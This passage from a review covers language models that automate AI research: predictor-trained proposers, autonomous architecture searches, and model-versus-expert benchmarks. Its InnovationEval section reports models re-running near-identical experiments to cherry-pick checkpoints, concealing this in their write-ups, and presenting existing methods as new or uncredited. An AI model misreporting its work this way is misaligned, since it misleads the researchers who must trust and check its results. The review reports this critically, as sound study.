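The main version had 96 training steps. The researchers calibrated the predictor after steps 16, 40 and 64 by running 31, 38 and 31 proposals, which brought the total to 200 real runs. They also gave the proposer some practice histories with predicted results, but kept these out of the predictor's records so that its mistakes could not become evidence for its later predictions.

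### Results on held-out tasks

The final test used 60 research situations involving ordinary language models and 18 involving diffusion language models. These situations came from ten tasks that differed from the training tasks in model size or amount of training. Each proposer made four proposals per situation, and the researchers tested each valid proposal by training a model. The next table shows gains in thousandths of a BPB for ordinary models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models.

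| Proposer | Ordinary: average gain | Ordinary: best of four | Ordinary: harmful proposals | Diffusion: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on 300 records | −12.19 | 5.51 | 71.5% | −3.09 |
| Qwen3.8-27B fine-tuned on successful records | −22.95 | 9.69 | 66.5% | −3.72 |
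| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| LM2LM | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

LM2LM reduced the loss of ordinary models by 1.28% on average, more than two and a half times the reduction GPT-6 Sol achieved. GPT-6 Sol had supplied the rewards, so the smaller model learned to make better proposals than its predictor could. This is plausible because judging a proposal is often easier than inventing one, as LM-Searcher also showed. But the training may not have been necessary. GPT-6 Sol could have written many proposals and used its own predictions to choose four, and the baselines do not include this simpler method.

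The average also overstates LM2LM's typical performance. About four fifths of its total gain on ordinary models came from the 12 situations in the Qwen3 family. Without them, it averaged 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the best baseline. LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 51.7% of situations. On Nanochat, its proposals made the model slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records beat it in all 17 situations. On diffusion models, LM2LM won in 72.2% of situations.

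Generating LM2LM's data cost about $40,100, compared with $60,000 for the 300 records in the other models' prompts. Training the proposer cost another $16,100, for a total of about $56,100. But GPT-6 Sol did slightly better on ordinary models without the records, so the cheaper baseline there needed no experimental data. On diffusion models, however, the records raised GPT-6 Sol's average gain from 1.98 to 4.94.

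Lin and colleagues also trained a version of the proposer with no Qwen3 experiments in its training tasks or the predictor's records. On the Qwen3 tasks, its average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with records from other families and 3.53 for the untrained proposer. This is good evidence that it learned more than which changes suit a particular family. However, the test covered only 12 situations from two tasks, and the Qwen3 models used the same training data and evaluation as the OLMo-3 models in the training set. The standard Qwen3 recipe was also easy to improve, since the best of four proposals from the untrained proposer gained 31.39 on average.

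### What happened with fixed records

The central test compared LM2LM with a version whose predictor kept the same 100 records throughout. Lin and colleagues extended training to 128 steps, with a fourth calibration for LM2LM, and actually ran each version's proposals at several points. With fixed records, the predictor ordered 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 (tau of about 0.44) but only 37% at step 128 (about −0.26), which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. With calibration, accuracy was still 61% at step 128 (about 0.22).

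Accuracy below chance means that the feedback was pushing the proposer in the wrong direction. At step 16, 18% of the proposals that the fixed predictor encouraged were below average for their group, and by step 128, 55% were. Accuracy probably fell below 50%, rather than just to 50%, because the proposer had learned to make the changes that the predictor overrated.

By then, the two versions were making different proposals, so their accuracies are not a direct comparison of the records. To isolate the effect of the records, the researchers scored the same LM2LM proposals with both sets:

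| Training step | Accuracy with the original 100 records | Accuracy with updated records |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49% | 64% |
| 96 | 46% | 61% |
| 128 | 44% | 61% |

The fixed records failed, for example, on a change to how many tokens Nanochat's optimizer processes before each weight update. The original records contained no example of this change, and GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward of 0.7 to 1.25, when its real reward on held-out tasks was about −1.46. Both versions initially included the change in about 30% of their Nanochat proposals. With fixed records, that share rose to 79% by step 64. In LM2LM, the first calibration tested seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change a reward of −1.66, close to the real value, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

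Calibration mostly prevented damage here. At step 96, LM2LM's average gain on Nanochat was −1.89, compared with −10.84 for the fixed version. In another case, the predictions were right from the start. The predictor favoured an optimizer with orthogonalised momentum for OLMo-3 and Qwen3 but not for Nanochat, and the proposer followed these predictions. On held-out tasks, switching to this optimizer improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it and all the Qwen3 ones.

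### Choosing which proposals to run

Calibrating on randomly chosen proposals worked less well than calibrating on the top-rated ones. With the same 200 real runs, it reduced the average gain on ordinary models from 17.06 to 10.84. The first random batch did not include the harmful Nanochat change, so the predictor kept favouring it until the second batch, after step 40. The proposer responded slowly, and the change's share still peaked at 80% at step 48. The first batch did include a change to how OLMo models combine information across a text, which happened to reduce the loss by 1.43% on one training task. The predictor generalised too much from this real result and began to favour the change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the held-out OLMo proposals, where it made the models worse on average.

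The extra runs also helped when they were used to collect more varied records before training instead of for calibration. A version with 100 of these additional records reached an average gain of 14.76, only 2.3 less than LM2LM at step 96, although LM2LM beat it in 70% of situations. The reported confidence intervals do not cover variation between repeated training runs, so the exact size of this advantage is uncertain.

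Independent work supports testing the candidates that a search is likely to choose. In *Online Surrogate Repair*, Feng, Torr and Andreis (2026) used numerical predictors on artificial design problems. In one test, 32 targeted evaluations reduced regret by 0.41 to 0.42 on a scale based on each problem's range of results, while 32 random ones reduced it by 0.05. The random evaluations improved the predictor's average accuracy more, but often left its misleading peaks in place.

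In a second test, a language-model agent searched for good designs over 200 rounds. Spreading the 32 real evaluations over the search left 44% less regret than using them all beforehand. Feng and colleagues also compared rules for choosing which designs to evaluate. Choosing the design with the highest predicted score, which is close to LM2LM's rule, left a regret of 0.098. Choosing by expected improvement, which also accounts for the predictor's uncertainty, left a regret of 0.055. LM2LM might therefore work better if GPT-6 Sol estimated its uncertainty along with each gain.

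Ma and Zhao found a similar advantage when repairing an existing predictor. Correcting its highest predictions first made it reliable again after 50 to 530 corrections, while random corrections had not done so even after 6,400. But when they trained a predictor from scratch, labelling only the candidates with the highest predictions required three times as many labels as random sampling. These results favour starting with varied experiments and adding targeted ones later, as LM2LM does.

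Researchers have used parts of this approach in architecture search for years. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used a predictor only to make a shortlist, then trained the shortlisted networks. *Stronger NAS with Weaker Predictors* (2021) repeatedly fitted new predictors to the part of the search space that looked most promising.

### How much real training predictions can replace

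The main version of LM2LM used about 24,600 predicted rewards and 200 real experiments for its reinforcement learning, so more than 99% of the evaluations were predictions. The real runs still accounted for about 98% of the $40,100 cost, and the predictions cost less than $900. Any large saving would therefore have to come from removing the real runs, but the fixed-record test suggests that without them the training would eventually reward the wrong changes.

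Training entirely on predictions does not always fail, though. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), Yang, Sarwar and colleagues trained agents to solve Kaggle-style machine-learning tasks. They used the same type of language model as both agent and predictor, so the agent could not simply learn from a stronger model. Scores are average percentiles on the competitions' leaderboards, for a 9-billion-parameter agent:

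| Training rewards | Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 9.6 | – |
| Predictions only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Real results only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions, with about 10% of groups also run for real | 21.6 | 349 |

Predicted rewards alone gave about 70% of the improvement that real rewards gave, with less than a third of the compute. The mathematical analysis shows why more training may not close the gap. Random errors matter less as the updates get smaller, but a persistent bias in the rewards can leave a permanent shortfall. The best version used its real results to correct the predictions and to decide how much weight to give each kind of feedback. Mixing real and predicted rewards without these corrections gave a score of only 16.8.

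The most defensible use of a predictor is therefore to reduce the number of real experiments while keeping enough to check where the search is going. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) likewise recommends keeping real execution for verification and for cases where the predictor is uncertain. Candidates with confident predictions also need some checking, because a search may find ones about which the predictor is confidently wrong.

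LM2LM's held-out models had only 115 million to 486 million parameters, so how well it would work at a larger scale is unknown. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Calibrating directly on large models, with 200 runs of 10,000 GPU-hours each, would cost about $28 million at the prices Lin and colleagues used. They tested individual proposals rather than a full research project, in which each result influences the next experiment.

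The evidence also comes mainly from one research group. Several of the LM2LM researchers worked on the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, and one co-wrote the study by Yang and colleagues. Independent studies by Feng and colleagues and by Ma and Zhao support targeted real evaluations, but neither used predicted rewards to train a language model.

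## Reports of autonomous architecture discovery

Several research groups have had language models run a whole architecture research programme. The models read earlier papers, propose designs, write and debug the code, start the training runs and decide what to try next. The loop is much the same as in the search experiments, but there is no fixed list of design options, and some programmes test more than a thousand candidates. Four such systems (Genesys, ASI-Arch, AIRA-Compose and a team of 16 agents) all found architectures that did slightly better than good human designs. The accounts of these systems are good evidence that such a system can produce a useful architecture. They are detailed but have weak controls, so they provide much weaker evidence about which part of the system is responsible for the result.

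### Genesys: review first, then train

Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, described Genesys, which looks for alternatives to the Transformer. It represents each design as a tree of code units and works like this:

1. Select one or two earlier designs, along with related work from a library of 297 papers.
2. Have a language model propose replacing one unit, combining units from two designs or starting from scratch.
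3. Have a second language model review the proposal, compare it with past ones and give it a score. Continue only if the score is above a threshold.
4. Write the code one unit at a time. A program checks that each unit works, and another language model rates its quality out of five, with three as the pass mark.
5. Train the design and add the results to the record.

Genesys trained many designs with 14 million parameters and progressively fewer at larger sizes, up to 350 million. It produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. The best were ahead of comparable Transformer and Mamba2 models on six of nine common benchmarks. (Mamba2 is a human design that needs less computation than a Transformer on long texts.)

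Winning six of nine tests is a modest result, because a design exactly as good as a single rival would do at least that well about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. Chance is less likely to produce wins over more than one rival, but these designs were the best of more than a thousand, which makes a lucky result more likely. Genesys tested no design above 350 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the advantage would last in larger models.

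### ASI-Arch: 1,773 experiments on linear attention

A Transformer with standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention condenses the earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, so computation grows in proportion to the length, but the memory may lose details.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system built to improve on DeltaNet, a linear attention architecture designed by humans. In each round, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and notes drawn from about 100 papers. It then writes a new design as code. Other language models check whether the idea is new and whether the code is sound, fix programs that crash, and compare the new design's results with those of similar designs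 to draw lessons for later rounds.

The score that decides which designs become parents is

$$\text{Fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right].$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in loss and benchmark accuracy, and the function σ flattens out so that neither can dominate. The last term, which makes up a third of the score, is a language model's rating between 0 and 1, based on complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty.

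Xu and colleagues narrowed down the designs in three stages, using about 20,000 GPU-hours in all:

1. They trained 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters.
2. They trained about 150 of those with 340 million parameters, and 105 reached what they call state-of-the-art results.
3. They trained five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens.

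The next table gives the results of the last stage. The first column is the average accuracy, in percent, on eight benchmarks that the search had used, and the second is the average on six others. Perplexity measures error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Model | Search benchmarks | New benchmarks | All 14 | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 | 17.00 |
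| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 | 16.84 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 | 16.66 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 | 16.18 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 | 16.05 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 | 15.77 |
| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 | 16.65 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 | 16.26 |

The best new design, FusionGatedFIRNet, beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. All five new designs split the work among several paths, such as one for nearby words and one for distant ones, and use learned gates to weight the paths.

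### How much of the gain is real

FusionGatedFIRNet led DeltaNet by 1.52 points on the search benchmarks but by only 0.25 on the new ones. The average lead for all five designs fell from 0.77 points to 0.29. Xu and colleagues take the 0.29-point lead as confirmation that the gains are not due to overfitting. The drop suggests that some of the gains are due to overfitting, although several of the new benchmarks may be too hard for models of this size to show much difference.

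Differences this small are also sensitive to chance. On one of the new benchmarks, a reading test called QA4MRE, every score is a multiple of 1/120, so DeltaNet leads Mamba2 there by one question. Gated DeltaNet's overall score is 0.58 points below DeltaNet's, and most of that difference comes from one benchmark, BoolQ, where it scored almost seven points lower. Each model has one score per benchmark, with no error margin.

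Perplexity is better evidence because it averages over many predictions. Four of the five designs had clearly lower perplexity on WikiText than all three human designs, and the fifth tied with Mamba2, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result.

However, the comparison gave every model the same number of tokens, and the new designs process tokens more slowly. They trained at 3,426 to 4,168 tokens per second, compared with 5,063 for DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the same time. The new designs also used 42% to 99% more memory at their peak and processed prompts at little more than half DeltaNet's speed. Since linear attention is meant to save computation, leaving these differences out of the headline comparison is a serious omission. Training all the models for the same number of GPU-hours would show how much of the advantage remains.

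The count of 105 state-of-the-art architectures is less reliable than the results for the five finalists. The 340-million-parameter models were trained on about three tokens per parameter, versus 50 in the first stage and about 12 in the last. All the candidates were also compared with the same few baseline runs, so one unusually poor baseline run would have made many of them look good.

ASI-Arch also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network was seeing the tokens it was supposed to predict. That is usually the right explanation, but the rule would also have rejected a real improvement of that size.

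### The "AlphaGo moment" and the revision

The paper first appeared in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a title that refers to the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. The abstract called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of "Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and compared its designs to a famous AlphaGo move that surprised human players. It also reported the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery.

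Much of the criticism was about the wording. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter suspected that the designs all performed about equally well and that the supposed winners had been lucky. Another objected to the comparison with other people's achievements. In another LessWrong post, *asi arch does this hold up*, a critic dismissed the tone as hype but considered the engineering real and useful for testing many ideas quickly.

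The scaling law was the weakest of the claims. It rested on a graph showing the number of state-of-the-art designs rising almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. Any process with a constant success rate produces such a line, including one that learns nothing. If the system had been getting better at finding good designs, the line should have curved upwards.

Xu and colleagues later revised the paper, giving it a plainer title, counting 105 designs instead of 106, and referring to a near-linear trend instead of a scaling law. The new version also includes experiments with language models from 2026. In two repetitions of the search, each with 120 results, the best scores were 2.52 and 2.43, and progress over time was almost identical. These repetitions are evidence that the search is repeatable at 20 million parameters, but they do not retest the five finalists.

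No outside group appears to have published a replication, though one would be fairly easy because the code and all 105 architectures are public. The most useful replication would retrain the finalists and DeltaNet several times each, with equal GPU time.

### A research team of sixteen agents

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller search with better controls. The search used a team of 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had private notes and a profile from a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. All of them could read a shared record of proposals and results.

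In each iteration, one agent proposes a design. Two language models review it, one checking the mathematics and the other judging novelty and research value. If the proposal passes, the first agent revises it and another agent writes the code. Before training, the system checks that a training step takes less than 1.2 times as long as it does with the baseline, a human design from 2026 called Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2).

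After each agent has had one turn, the system gives the next turn to the agent *i* with the highest value of

$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}.$$

The first term is the agent's average reward, where a design earns a reward only if it improves on the team's best so far. *N*<sub>i</sub> is the number of turns the agent has had, so the second term favours agents with few turns, and *c* sets how strongly. Recent turns count for more in both terms.

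In 80 iterations, the team trained and evaluated 63 designs with 150 million parameters. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a second memory to GDN2's main one. The second memory holds context relevant to any query and updates first, so the main memory only has to correct the remaining error.

Four agents contributed to CFDN. One with a background in linear attention introduced the second memory, another changed what it represents, and one with expertise in adaptive filtering rescaled the corrections. The next version updated the main memory first, which improved perplexity but weakened reasoning and retrieval. A fourth agent responded to this failure by reversing the update order.

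Liu and colleagues also ran three versions of the team, each with one feature removed. The full system's best design scored 1.04 on their combined measure of improvement over GDN2. The best score was 0.76 without adaptive selection, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.54 without the different backgrounds. All versions evaluated between 63 and 68 designs, so the number of candidates tested does not explain the full team's higher score.

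These comparisons are more informative than ASI-Arch's, but each version ran only once, and each figure depends on a single design. The full team found CFDN in iteration 68 and would have missed it if the search had ended 13 iterations earlier.

### Language models as reviewers and judges

Genesys, ASI-Arch and the research team all use a language model's judgement to filter proposals before training, and ASI-Arch also includes that judgement in the score. This is a less precise version of the prediction task in the earlier tests, because the judgement covers novelty and soundness as well as likely performance.

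When a reviewer accepts a bad proposal, the wasted training run reveals the mistake, but a good proposal that is rejected never runs, so nobody learns of the error. In the research team's search, 17 of the 80 iterations produced no evaluated design because of rejections, withdrawals or failed code. The reviewers may have prevented 17 useless experiments, or they may have blocked a design better than CFDN.

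None of Cheng and colleagues' ablations removes the reviewers. Genesys's rate of working designs was about 86 percentage points higher than that of direct prompting, but they credit this to writing the code unit by unit, so it is not evidence that the reviewers can recognise good ideas. A simple test would be to train a random sample of rejected proposals and compare them with the accepted ones. For models of 20 or 150 million parameters, this would add little compute to the search.

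Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch's best design reduced the loss by 6.4% relative to DeltaNet, compared with 0.9% for OpenEvolve's best. But ASI-Arch's best came from a larger pool, because it produced about 45 valid designs (37.4% of attempts) and OpenEvolve produced about ten (8.3%). The two systems also differ in many other ways, so the judge's contribution remains unknown.

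The judge became more important as ASI-Arch's search went on. After about 900 designs, most of the top candidates were so far ahead of DeltaNet that the two measured terms in the score had flattened out, and differences in score depended more on the judge's ratings. The ratings kept rising to the end. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage more refined designs. But the ratings could have risen without any real improvement, as in the experiments with a fixed predictor. Loss and accuracy also kept improving, so the judge did not ruin the search.

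The judge's scale is also questionable. The judge gave DeltaNet 5 out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet 10, but Gated DeltaNet had the lower average accuracy in the final test.

### From small models to larger ones

All these searches use small models as proxies for large ones, which cost too much to train hundreds of times.

*Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the biggest jump in size from the models tested during the search to the final ones. The researchers, most of them at Meta, developed two systems. In one of them, AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to find good combinations of known building blocks, testing candidates with only millions of parameters. The researchers then scaled the best designs up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

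This produced 14 architectures, some based on the Transformer and others combining it with Mamba. At 1 billion parameters, they consistently outperformed both the human-designed Transformer Llama 3.2 and designs from an earlier automated search called Composer. On practical tasks, the best Transformer-based design improved accuracy by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and the best hybrid improved it by 3.8%.

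AIRA-Design, the second system, used 20 agents to write new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On two tasks from a long-text benchmark, their architectures came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best results from human-designed architectures. In a separate test, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 improved a small model's training script so that the model reached 0.968 bits per byte within a fixed training time, better than the published record.

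The table compares the four searches for new architectures.

| System | Size during search | Largest size tested | Result at larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesys | 14–350 million | 350 million | Not tested |
| ASI-Arch | 20 million | 1.3 billion | Best of five finalists 0.97 points ahead of DeltaNet |
| AIRA-Compose | Millions | 3 billion | Ahead of Llama 3.2 at 1 billion |
| Research team | 150 million | 1.3 billion | Ahead of GDN2 on every measure |

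The research team's result is the cleanest of these. Liu and colleagues took only the search's top design to 1.3 billion parameters, so they could not pick the luckiest of several. They also gave each model the same amount of computation instead of the same number of tokens. Even so, the size of CFDN's advantage changed a lot from one test to the next:

| Improvement over GDN2 | Search test, 150 million | Full test, 150 million | Full test, 1.3 billion |
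|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a fact from a long text | +21.1 points | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Common-sense reasoning | +0.2 points | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |
| WikiText perplexity | – | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |

CFDN's large gain in retrieval, which had helped it win the search, mostly disappeared in the full test at the same size. This was partly because the search used a simplified test in which the model did not have to write the answer, and probably partly because of the optimizer's curse. At 1.3 billion parameters, CFDN was still ahead on everything, but by small margins and for somewhat different reasons than at 150 million.

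The measure that guides the search also matters. When Liu and colleagues ran a search that rewarded only low perplexity, the winning design had a lower perplexity than CFDN on one of the two texts (46.4 compared with 52.3) but did worse on the other text, on reasoning and on retrieval.

These results show that some designs that win at small scale remain good at larger scale, but they don't show how well the small-scale tests rank designs. To find that out, researchers would also have to scale up a few average designs. If five random designs from ASI-Arch's 1,350 did as well at 1.3 billion parameters as the five finalists, the later stages of selection would have added nothing.

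### One agent over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records how a single agent behaved over about 100 experiments, whereas most reports of autonomous discovery concentrate on the winning architecture. The experiments took ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent's task was to improve an unusual image classifier that applies attention to channels (the features a network computes) rather than to regions of the image.

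The agent changed one thing at a time and kept each change only if accuracy improved. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first accepted change contributed 21.4 of those 27 points. It added a feed-forward layer, a standard part of Transformers, to each block, so most of the gain came from fixing an obvious weakness in the starting design.

Progress then slowed sharply:

| Experiments | Share accepted | Average gain per accepted change |
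|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 points |

The last of these gains, 0.17 points, amounts to 17 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so some of the accepted changes may have raised accuracy only by chance.

At that point, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to research papers. The share of experiments that changed the network's code, rather than just its settings, rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. They consider the range of actions open to an agent the most important influence on its productivity. However, they gave the agent explicit permission to change the code at the same time, which could account for much of the shift. The share of successful experiments barely changed, rising from 36% to 38%.

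The agent always built on its current best design and never went back to an earlier branch, even when stuck. After a bold idea failed, it made only small changes for several rounds. Near the end, it wrote in its notes that it should switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but its next proposal was another variation on the same one. Safdar and Saadeldin blame this mostly on their own rule for accepting changes, which kept only immediate improvements and so ruled out any design that had to get worse before it got better.

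Some of the agent's findings also did not hold when the researchers moved it to a larger model and a harder dataset. Mixup, a technique that blends training images, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points for a 5.8-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points for a 22-million-parameter model on CIFAR-100. The effects of two other settings reversed in the same way. The agent did not recheck its earlier conclusions until a person told it to. Because the dataset and the model changed together, the reversals cannot be attributed to model size alone.

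On the much larger ImageNet dataset, only two of the last 18 experiments succeeded. Together they raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, while the network grew from 22 to 27 million parameters, so even this small gain may be due to the network's size.

This is one run of one agent, but other agents also tend to avoid fundamental changes. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learns. On a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0, these 141 averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the other 122. Greater reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed the learning method from 8% to 64%, so the difference in scores may partly reflect reasoning effort as well as the deeper changes.

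Safdar and Saadeldin suggest reserving part of the budget for bold ideas, keeping several lines of research open at once, and retesting old conclusions whenever the scale changes, but they did not test these remedies. The research team's results give some support to keeping several lines open, since the agents without different backgrounds found their best design in iteration 22 and did not improve on it in the remaining 58 iterations.

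## Comparisons with human researchers and records from AI laboratories

ASI-Arch and the other discovery systems had no human competitors working on the same problem with the same compute, so their results don't show whether a language model chooses experiments better than a researcher would. A few 2026 studies compare models with people more directly. On well-defined tasks with a clear score, the best model used its experiments more efficiently than experts did. But when models had to invent a method or answer an open research question, they fell far short of the human work. AI laboratories' own records show agents completing a growing share of research tasks, though mostly tasks a researcher had already defined.

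### TasteVal: experts and models under the same limits

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures "experimental research taste", which is skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them once someone has chosen the problem. Its eight tasks come from AI research on text and images, and include selecting training data, pretraining language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

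The test divides the work between two roles to separate judgement from programming skill. The Researcher, the model or person under test, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 processor and reports the result. The Researcher sees validation scores, but a hidden test score decides the outcome. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first.

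Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. The models had six attempts per task, and their results were averaged. This puts the models at a disadvantage, because the test compares a typical run of a model with the best of about three people.

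The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

Here *s* is the worse of the two sides' final scores, and *C*(*s*) is the processor time each side used to reach it. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30, equivalent to matching the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have beaten the experts. An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, most of it salary.

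### Faster, but not much better

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way. They have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

Diminishing returns probably explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert's score is 0.95 after 15 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 after 15 hours, so its multiplier is 40/15, or about 2.7, even though its score after 40 hours is only 5% higher than the expert's. Once models are close to the expert's level, a small improvement in quality can therefore produce a large increase in the multiplier. The multiplier still helps estimate how much time a laboratory would save, but it is a poor guide to how much better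 the results would be.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and it classified none as having a component that was new to the literature. It also found none among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions had no new components either. Of these, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined existing components and 8% changed one of the components. Combining known methods well was evidently enough to win, so TasteVal provides almost no information about whether models or experts would be better at inventing new ones.

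The best experts were more careful about noise than Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

The models also did worse without a clear score. In harder versions of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring function. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt these versions, and their performance might have fallen just as much.

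### Forecasting the next score

TasteVal also includes a forecasting test based on 1,173 experiments from 120 earlier runs. A model reads the task, the earlier experiments in the run with their scores, and the description of the next experiment, then predicts that experiment's validation score. Jaffe and Sherburn divide each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run and cap the result at 2.

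Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, the researchers reran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. They concluded that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. Current models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and this floor, or a little over 40% of the gap from the stronger baseline of 0.561.

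If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The interval depends on progress following an S-shaped curve, so it does not allow for a sudden change of pace. The average error has fallen by only about 0.05 per year, so better forecasts are unlikely to be the main reason for the rapid growth in the compute multiplier.

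Because this test measures prediction error rather than ranking, the rank correlations in the earlier tests are better evidence of how well models choose between experiments.

Forecasts may still help during a run. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions in advance, along with conditions for stopping a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real improvement.

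### Epoch AI's test of inventing a method

TasteVal tests how well a model uses known methods. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built InnovationEval to test whether a model can find a new one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique developed by humans in which a language model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

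On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method seems to have been copied from earlier ones, and it made training much slower. Comparing scores after similar training time and excluding improvements from repeated runs reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The write-ups by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made the results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept favourable results. Fable 5's notes describe this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. This can create a sizeable false gain, since the best of eight identical runs will be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. The write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. A laboratory would therefore have to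 check such results carefully, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, though it did not mention SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Neither model matched the original result, despite their likely knowledge of the method.

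This test covers only one method, and it holds the models to a demanding standard by comparing them with a published success. Human researchers with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to find anything as good as SDPO. The results are good evidence that these models could not reliably find a method that good, but they do not show how far the models were behind a typical researcher.

### Two unpublished research questions

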